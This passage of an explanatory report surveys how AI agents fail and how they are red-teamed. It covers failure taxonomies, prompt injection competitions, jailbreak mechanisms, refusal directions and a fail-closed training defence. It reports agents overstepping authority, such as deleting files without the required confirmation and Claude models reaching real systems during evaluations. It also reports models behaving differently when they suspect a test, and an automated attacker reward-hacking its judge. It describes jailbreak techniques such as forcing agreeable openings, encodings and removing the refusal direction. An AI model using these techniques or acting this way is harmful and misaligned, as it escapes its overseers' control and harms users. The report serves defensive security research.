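The forwarded file also fits OWASP's entries for prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. All three labels apply because they describe different parts of the incident. Prompt injection was the method of attack, excessive agency was an existing weakness, and disclosure was the result. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for agentic AI* describes a similar chain of entries in the list for agents, in which a hijacked goal leads to misused tools and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent too much.

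Microsoft's categories overlap too. Instructions hidden in a tool's description could count as either supply chain compromise or plugin abuse. Microsoft added goal hijacking partly because the 2025 taxonomy hadn't clearly separated how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants it to do.

Overlap between categories matters little when testers use a list for ideas, but it makes incident counts unreliable, since one firm may record an incident under prompt injection and another may record the same kind under disclosure. Separate fields for the entry point, the weakness and the result would avoid much of the problem. OWASP's *Resources Library* provides a "crosswalk" that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls. It helps people translate between schemes, but they still have to choose a label for each incident.

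Similar categories in different schemes don't confirm one another if the same people worked on both. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* explains that its red team helped to shape OWASP's list for agents, so it's unsurprising that goal hijacking and supply chain attacks appear in both Microsoft's scheme and OWASP's.

### Classifying what agents did

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) classify failures by the agent's behaviour, using 16 categories in five groups: misunderstanding the user, pursuing the wrong goal, becoming unreliable under misleading or prolonged input, escaping supervision, and exceeding authority. For each category they prepared 67 scenarios in which an agent with simulated tools did a job while another model, playing an outside user, pressed it to cut corners. On average, the 12 agents they tested behaved unsafely in 47.1%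 of runs. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers then examined step-by-step records of 170 unsafe runs. For each run, they identified what triggered the failure, the earliest unsafe decision, the boundary the agent crossed and what it should have done. Four causes accounted for 143 of the runs: weak reasoning about authority (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and poor reasoning about consequences (26). In 93 runs, the agent had done something unsafe by its second turn, so a control that checked only the final answer would often have come too late.

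Each category has a suggested safeguard. The building firm's incident fits "inducement vulnerability", which includes cases where an agent treats outside text as an order. The safeguard is to track where each instruction came from and hold back high-risk actions that originate in outside content. The assistant could still read mail from a stranger, and could still send a bid file when the estimator asked. This is more precise than removing access to the folder, but it works only if the software can identify which text led to the action.

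The traces show where a control could have intervened in more detail than a list of risks does, but the totals are a poor guide to how common each cause is. Llama-3.3-70B supplied 50 of the 170 runs, and some of the causes repeat the category. For example, "objective drift" is the main cause of all 13 failures in the category of that name. The researchers also chose the 16 categories before they ran the tests, so a kind of failure they hadn't thought of would have had no scenarios.

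### Would two people choose the same label?

Microsoft describes building its taxonomy from red-teaming, internal review and outside interviews, but doesn't mention testing whether two people would independently classify the same failures the same way. Jia and colleagues tested agreement on a simpler judgement. Two people independently labelled each of 160 runs as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 80%. If each person called about half of the runs unsafe, they would agree on about half by chance. The correction for chance that Goel and colleagues applied to models would then give (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 is complete agreement.

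Choosing among 16 categories is probably harder than choosing between safe and unsafe. Reviewers rated the scenarios' category labels 4.28 out of 5 on average, but rating an existing label is easier than assigning one.

One published trace shows how people could disagree about classifying a failure. A user asked a file assistant for a list of old files that might be worth deleting, then told it to delete a batch without checking each item. The assistant, running Gemini-2.5-Flash, did so, although its instructions required explicit confirmation for any deletion. The researchers classified this as misinterpreting the user's intent. But that intent seems clear enough, and another analyst could reasonably say that the assistant gave in to pressure or exceeded its authority.

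The four model judges disagreed sharply about some categories, although most pairs of judges gave the same verdict on more than 85% of runs overall. GPT-5.4 found relatively few failures in the categories for resisting correction and for leaving too little evidence to reconstruct what happened, while Llama-4-Maverick called about 85% of runs in each of the two unsafe. A company that used these results to decide where to spend money could reach opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

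### Harm with no attacker

Suppose instead that the message to the building firm came from a real client, who asked for "the latest figures" on her own project, and the assistant sent her the bid file by mistake. NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS have no category that naturally fits this incident, because nobody attacked anything. Microsoft's taxonomy classifies it as a "misinterpretation of instructions". Jia and colleagues classify it as "intent misinterpretation" and suggest requiring confirmation of the specific action and its target. Marking the email as untrusted would not prevent this mistake, but removing the assistant's access to the bid folder would.

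OWASP's list of risks for language models is partly about attackers, but one entry, excessive agency, also covers damage that results from a model's ambiguous or unexpected output. That entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident records.

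OWASP's ranking and the incident records agree much less about prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would fall outside the top ten if OWASP ranked risks only by recorded incidents. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, is among the most frequent risks in those records but ranks seventh. OWASP says companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, and a rare attack may also do more damage than a common error. But a company that followed the ranking alone could spend too little on preventing ordinary mistakes.

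Red-teaming can add to this imbalance. All seven of Microsoft's 2026 additions describe attacks or information that helps attackers, as we would expect from a team whose job is to attack. Jia and colleagues include categories for accidents, but a simulated user pressures the agent in every scenario, so their results don't show how often agents fail without that pressure. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, nobody pressured the coding agents, but about half of their chains of requests still ended with a failing test.

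## How do security engineers find and test these failures?

A taxonomy lists the failures to look for, and testers red-team a system to find out which of them it has. But people use the term "red-teaming" for very different exercises. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the industry's exercises and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company's statement that it has red-teamed a model means little unless we know who attacked what, how often they tried and how they decided that an attack had worked.

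*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team works. The team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The paper distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run the same set of questions on many models. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find new harms.

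### Deciding what to attack

An exercise starts with a *threat model*, which describes who might cause harm, to what and by what means. Microsoft's model has five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the building firm's case, the system is the email assistant with its inbox, file search and outgoing mail. The actor might be a rival firm that can email the assistant but has no login. The impact is that the rival learns the price in a sealed bid. The testers have to find the weakness and the techniques that exploit it.

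An ordinary user who means no harm can also trigger these failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for such a user to get harmful content by accident than for an attacker to extract the same content on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

Security engineers advise testers to start from the impact and work backwards. If the impact is a leaked bid price, the team can list the ways the price might get out, such as an attachment, a quotation in a reply or a summary sent to the wrong client. A team that starts from its favourite attack instead might spend a week getting the assistant to write rude poems and still not know whether the bid is safe.

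The team then agrees on which parts of the system it may attack, which accounts and data it may touch, and what it must leave alone. This scope should depend on what the system can do and where people use it. If a small model can't decode scrambled text, there's little point in attacking it with scrambled instructions. A model also poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write a novel.

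Testing only the model misses much of what can go wrong. For example, Microsoft's team found that a video application used an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed this. Microsoft also warns that tests of the model alone won't reveal contaminated sessions or false claims of authority between agents, because these failures develop over several steps. It wants red teams to test for all seven of its new failure modes.

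### Choosing the attackers

Security engineers traditionally use expert testers to find these failures. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, used seven experts hired through a specialist company. They worked 144 hours for about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 worked on at least one model, which comes to about $50 per working attack.

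Experts are good at combining weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one Microsoft operation, they found out which internal functions an application had, then went on to extract private data. Experts are also needed to judge harms that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a chatbot's replies could hurt a user who has just lost a relative. But they can try only 20 strategies an hour, which is too slow to measure rare failures.

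Software can make many more attempts than human testers can. Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, an open-source program that produces variations on an attack, sends them and scores the answers. OpenAI has trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one when they resist it and still finish their task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

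OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people at attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition, and GPT-Red found working attacks in far more of the scenarios. But the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try. Training GPT-Red also took about as much computing power as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's main models, so most companies couldn't use this method.

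Public competitions bring in many more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. The agents had simulated tools and worked in 44 scenarios. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of target behaviour. Attacks placed in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

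*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that tested only planted instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

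A competition can find a few unusually talented attackers. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked almost unchanged on several models and scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single person. The conditions weren't realistic, though. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't follow up on a reply. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

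A *bug bounty* pays outsiders to report flaws in real products. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agent harnesses that companies use. Outsiders are useful partly because they don't share the company's assumptions about where the danger lies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, for example, people reported three flaws in Anthropic's coding agent that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic lists these among the risks it had missed. A bounty can't show how often attacks succeed, because nobody reports failed attempts.

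The most realistic test is an attack on the whole deployed system. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an agent that ran a vending machine in its office, took orders on Slack and set its own prices. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three, which suggests that success in simulation can carry over to a live system.

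Whole-system tests include the filters and permissions that tests of a bare model leave out. Wallace and colleagues say that their own tests of bare models overstate how often a real attacker would succeed. But the result of a whole-system test applies to only one configuration. If a firm later lets its assistant open shared folders, the old result is only weak evidence about the new configuration.

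Success rates from these methods aren't comparable, because they count different things:

| Test | Attackers | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Render Before Reading* | 7 paid experts | 2,894 | 386 | 13% of strategies worked on at least one model |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 contestants | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 12.7% of user sessions, or about 3.4% of attempts |
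| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 contestants | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% of attempts |

The first two rates look almost the same, but a session in the competition could contain many attempts.

### How many attempts are enough?

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes repeated attempts are independent. At Claude Opus 4.7's rate of about 0.1% per attempt, it gives 9.5% after 100 attempts, but Anthropic reports 5–6%.

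Rounding could explain the whole difference. Any rate from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, and the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9% for that range. A rate of 0.057% would give about 5.5%.

Attempts on the same task also aren't independent. Suppose 93% of tasks resist every attack, and each attempt on the other 7% succeeds 1.4% of the time. The average success rate is still about 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on only 5.3% of tasks, because most attempts went to tasks that resist every attack. For any given average, differences in success rate between tasks always reduce the share of tasks on which repeated attempts succeed.

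Learning from earlier attempts has the opposite effect. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that could see the results of its earlier attempts. Given the same number of attempts, the second succeeded on more problems, and its lead grew as the number of attempts increased. Anthropic's 100 attempts were adaptive too, so learning should have pushed its figure above 9.5%. The figure was lower, which suggests that rounding, uneven tasks or both outweighed the learning. We can't separate these effects because Anthropic doesn't say exactly what the percentage counts.

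The competition results show how much attack success can vary between tasks. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Some of the gap is because contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly. Even so, the 0.5% average hides the difference between the 13 scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded and the 24 where none did, and a company needs to know which group its own product resembles.

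Robustness seems to have improved. Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.7, from successful attacks in the 2025 competition. In 2025, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. The two results may come from different procedures, but the gap between nearly 100% and Opus 4.7's 5–6% is too large to dismiss.

#### What does a clean result prove?

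Suppose the building firm's testers send the assistant 300 malicious emails and it resists them all. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a rival who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

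As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, and the assistant always responded to the same email in the same way, they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5%. Most important, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who studies the assistant and writes something different.

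### Deciding whether an attack worked

Nobody can read 1.8 million conversations, so software has to judge most of them. Dziemian and colleagues used an ordinary program to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as marking a particular email as read. They also used a language model to score the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. An attack had to score above 7 on each criterion. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't tune it on their own data.

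Programs detect harm well when it is a definite action. Language models are more flexible judges but less reliable. Jia and colleagues' judges, described in the previous section, sometimes disagreed sharply. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models can identify hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so their team has had to ask specialists in those fields.

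As with a classifier's alarms, even a small error rate matters when real successes are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 attacks truly succeed. If the judge misses 20% of the successes and wrongly passes 0.5% of the failures, it reports 40 real successes and about 50 false ones. The reported rate of 0.9% is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the reported successes are false. Testers can correct for this if they check a sample by hand to estimate both error rates:

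true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

Here the correction gives (0.9% − 0.5%) / (1 − 0.005 − 0.2), or about 0.5%. It is only as accurate as the hand-checked sample. If the false positive rate were 0.7% instead of 0.5%, the estimate would fall by half.

The 2025 competition used AI judges first and let contestants appeal to human experts. Appeals catch attacks that the AI judges wrongly rejected, but contestants have no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accept one. The organisers applied a stricter judge before adding attacks to their benchmark.

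An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge instead of the target. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-Red could have done this by editing parts of a task that a real attacker couldn't reach, so OpenAI used programs and language models to reject invalid attacks.

### Severity, repair and retest

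Once testers have confirmed an attack, they judge how serious it is. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this is usually straightforward for conventional software flaws, since testers can reproduce and explain them. Harmful output from a model is harder to assess, because one bad answer doesn't show how often the same prompt would produce it, or which similar prompts would. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

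Testers should repeat an attack before they rate it. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Severity also depends on what the attack costs and what the attacker stands to gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth. If a working attack costs $50 and the price in the sealed bid is worth $100,000 to a rival, the building firm is far from meeting that aim.

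At Microsoft, the red team reports the problem and the product team fixes it. One weakness may need several fixes. For the video application, the product team updated the faulty component and also isolated it from the network, so that a future flaw in it would do less harm.

After a fix, the testers attack again. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several of these *break-fix cycles* because a fix can introduce new problems. A retest should also check that the system still does its job. In one experiment, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter against prompt injection, but only 39% with it. Even with the filter, a determined attacker succeeded on 90% of the attacked tasks.

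### Why old attacks flatter new defences

Rerunning old attacks is the easiest way to retest a defence. Many researchers have tested defences in much the same way, using fixed collections of known attacks. However, a defence can get better at recognising those attacks without getting any better at resisting others.

The filter experiment comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three relied on special instructions in the prompt, three on training against known attacks, four on filters, and two on checks meant to be hidden from the attacker.

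The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence. An attacker generated a batch of attacks, scored them against the defended system, and used the most promising to write the next batch. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a mathematical optimisation method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search program that used a language model to rewrite attacks, or a crowd of more than 500 people competing for $20,000.

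Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the prompting defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with the new ones. For one of the trained defences, it rose from 2% to 96%. Even against the most resistant filter, the attacker succeeded on 71% of tasks. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew how it worked.

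Some of the increase comes from repetition. A fixed attack is a single text, whereas the search program could make up to 800 attempts at each task, although the median number needed for a first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates don't show which defence is best.

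A perfect result against one attack can be misleading. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack on all 80 tasks in the sample, but the search program succeeded on 75% of them. Zero failures in 80 trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 4%, but that limit applies only to the fixed attack.

As a group, people did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. But up to 500 people might try a scenario, and the program got only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

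Success rates per attempt from this competition can be misleading because the rules rewarded the shortest working attack. In one scenario, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a filter and 23.8% of the time with one. Contestants who had found a working attack probably raised the second rate by repeatedly resubmitting shorter versions of it, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them.

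The study didn't test agents that commit to a plan before they read any outside text. In most of the chosen tasks, instructions planted in that text couldn't have changed the plan, so the attacks would have failed by design. These agents can do a narrower range of work, and a later section discusses them.

Newer results show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though at much lower success rates. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in OpenAI's fixed set from the Gray Swan competition, after one grading error was corrected. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker built by someone else might succeed more often.

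### When a model suspects a test

Models can pick up signs that they are being tested, as the Claude model that identified its benchmark did. If a model behaves differently when it picks up these signs, the test results may not apply to real use.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and oversteps its authority in 0.1% of those runs. In the other 20%, which it mistakes for real work, it oversteps 5% of the time. The testers will measure 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. Once the agent is in use and takes all its work to be real, the rate will be 5%. More runs of the same test will only measure the 1.1% more precisely.

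The error can also go the other way, since a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a possible example. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during three security evaluations (covered in a later section). The models' instructions said the environment was simulated, and when the models came across evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit what they had been told. Anthropic hasn't yet established how much the models understood.

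A test result alone doesn't show whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested made it look safer or more dangerous. Engineers can check by changing the clues that suggest a test and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic is rerunning its models with small changes to the test environment and examining their internal workings for signs of what they took to be real. Companies can also compare test results with the same model's behaviour in ordinary use.

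A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for hard limits. Testers can check whether a firewall blocks a connection by trying it themselves, and the result doesn't depend on what any model believes.

### Keeping the test itself safe

A red-team exercise can do real damage. Evaluations of hacking ability are especially risky because testers often switch off some of the model's safeguards to see what it can do, and the tasks reward persistence in getting around obstacles. Testers also run these evaluations thousands of times. If something has a 0.1% chance of escaping the test environment in any one run, an escape is almost certain to happen at least once in 5,000 runs.

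Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. In August 2026 it published the practices it now follows and asks outside organisations to follow when they test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

The first is a sealed sandbox. By default, it should connect only to the model, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out beforehand, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. People should supervise this trial closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

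Testers should also check that the task is solvable. If a target is offline or a puzzle has no solution, an agent will often look for another way to finish, and that may take it outside the exercise.

Next, the prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and it should phrase limits as instructions, not as claims. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real. An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. The names of fictional targets also need checking, because in one case the target had the same name as a real website.

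Finally, a monitor given the scope of the exercise should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model acts outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the runs, too late to stop anything. Its new classifier for internal tests blocks suspicious actions before they run.

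These are sensible precautions, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence of how well they work together. When it searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, which supports the advice to verify the set-up every time.

A successful attack prompt is also dangerous to keep where AI agents can read it. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Then somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

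## Why does safety training not stop jailbreaks?

Developers train their models at length to refuse harmful requests, yet red teams still find jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons that researchers still cite: a model's training goals can conflict, and safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gives the model its abilities.

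### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible. If a user asks for a forged invoice, the model can refuse without disobeying any other instruction. A jailbreak can make the goals conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions about how to answer, which the model can't follow if it refuses.

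Instructions that get a model to open its answer with agreement can defeat safety training, partly because each new token depends on the text so far. Few documents agree to something and refuse it in the next sentence, so an answer that opens with agreement will probably continue that way. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, but complies 90% of the time once it has opened with agreement. A plain request for a forged invoice then succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If the attacker adds instructions that produce an agreeable opening half the time, the request succeeds 45% of the time.

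Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Telling the model to begin with an agreeable phrase worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting. Forbidding common refusal phrases worked on eight (25%), compared with none when they reversed the rules. With so few requests, the first difference could be chance, but the second is less likely to be.

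They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training formula. For InstructGPT, which they describe as the basis for GPT-4, training maximises roughly

preference score − *β* × drift from the original model + *γ* × skill at predicting ordinary text,

where *β* and *γ* set the weight of each term. Safety affects only the preference score, and the other two terms pull the model back towards ordinary text. Developers can give safety more weight, but this has a cost. Claude v1.3, which had apparently had training against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack in the study. It also refused a harmless request in the same format.

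### Safety training that covers too little

Pre-training includes many languages, codes and formats, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly ordinary requests. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training never covered, which Wei and colleagues call *mismatched generalisation*. When they put requests into a common computer encoding, GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mainly because it couldn't understand the rest.

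*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. The 2023 results fit this idea. On Claude v1.3, telling the model to start with an agreeable opening never worked alone, forbidding the usual refusal phrases worked on 16% of requests, and an encoding attack worked on 38%, but all three together worked on 66%. For both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, every request succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks. On a second set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

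A filter that is less capable than the model it protects can have the same weakness, because it can't flag a request it can't decode. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model.

Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data or the models' internals, so their evidence was indirect. They showed that the two ideas are useful for designing attacks, but this doesn't establish why the attacks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the causes as insufficiently understood.

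### Which jailbreaks would work on a person?

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried six kinds of attack on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives each attack's average success rate across the models before any added defence. The last column is a judgement, since nobody tried these attacks on people.

| Attack | Average success | Would it work on a person? |
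|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text that a program has optimised against the model | 44% | No |
| A request with its words in reverse order | 39% | No. Anyone who worked out the request could still refuse it |
| A role-play script that a program has refined | 39% | Rarely |
| A disguise, often fictional, that another model keeps revising | 24% | Sometimes |
| Role-play scripts that people have shared online | 20% | Rarely |
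| Persuasion, such as an appeal to logic or authority | 4% | Yes |

Persuasion, the attack most like an ordinary confidence trick, worked least often, partly because the researchers tailored some of the other attacks to each model. But they didn't tailor the reversed requests either, and those worked about nine times as often as persuasion. Success rates also varied widely between models, with reversed requests succeeding 10% of the time on Llama2-7B and 82% on Gemma2-9B.

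Competing objectives explain the attacks that would also work on people. A pharmacist wants to help customers and to keep dangerous drugs from people who would misuse them, so a caller with a convincing story about a hospital emergency can use the pharmacist's wish to help to get around that caution. Mismatched generalisation has no human counterpart, because a pharmacist who can decode a scrambled request for a dangerous drug will treat it like any other request for that drug.

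### What happens inside the model when it refuses?

A model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a *refusal direction* in this space, they average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmless prompts that it answers.

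As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction affects what the model does. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. If a model had only two activations and refusal lay along the first, removing refusal from the point (5, 2) would give (0, 2) and leave everything else about the prompt unchanged.

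Later research found that refusal involves more than one direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the model still refused 20% of harmful requests after the direction was removed, down from 68%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The different kinds of refusal probably share a core, with additional features that affect how the model words the refusal.

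Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the end of the user's words, the models' activations mostly reflected whether the request was harmful. Chat software then adds a few standard markers to close the user's turn, and at the end of those markers the activations mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Without the markers, Llama3-8B refused 59% of harmful requests, down from 96%.

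To show that the two signals have different effects, the researchers asked the model whether harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so the model complies with a request that it still represents as harmful.

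This suggests a defence that reads the harmfulness signal directly and blocks requests it marks as harmful, whatever the model writes. One version performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. An attacker who targeted the harmfulness signal might get past this defence more often.

### Training several ways to refuse

An electric lock is *fail-open* if it opens when the power fails. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is also fail-open, because suppressing one direction is often enough to make the model comply, even if other refusal directions exist. All six of their attacks weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

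Their remedy is to train a model to refuse in several independent ways. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

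After ten rounds, the researchers choose the version that best resists attacks on a separate set of 50 harmful prompts. They remove directions only during training, so the finished model can use all of them.

They tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, using the six attacks in the table and, for most tests, 200 harmful prompts. It cut attack success by 90.3–97.3% in relative terms, depending on the model, and the average success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. They re-optimised three of the attacks against each defended model, which makes the result more convincing than if they had only rerun old attacks.

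Redundancy seems to explain at least part of the improvement. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the finished Llama3-8B, it still complied with only 1% of harmful requests. A version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round complied with 97%. But the last five directions showed almost no activity on harmful prompts, so the model may also refuse in some way these directions don't capture.

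The method has limits:

- The defended models refused more harmless requests. On prompts that only sound dangerous, the share they answered fell from 92% to 80%.
- A rival training method allowed 2.1% of attacks to succeed, and the difference from 1.6% wasn't statistically significant. The rival did refuse more harmless requests.
- Reversed requests still worked on Gemma2-9B 21.5% of the time.
- An attacker who could write the first few words of the answer succeeded more than 80% of the time on the defended Llama3-8B. This is the most direct way to exploit the tendency to continue as one has begun.
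- Repeated attempts still helped. After 7,200 random variations per request, attackers had succeeded on 14% of requests with Llama2-7B, down from 98% before the training.

The method reduced average attack success from 46.0% to 1.9% on Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model. Coalson and Hong didn't test models trained to reason before answering, and cautioned that refusal may work differently in them.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

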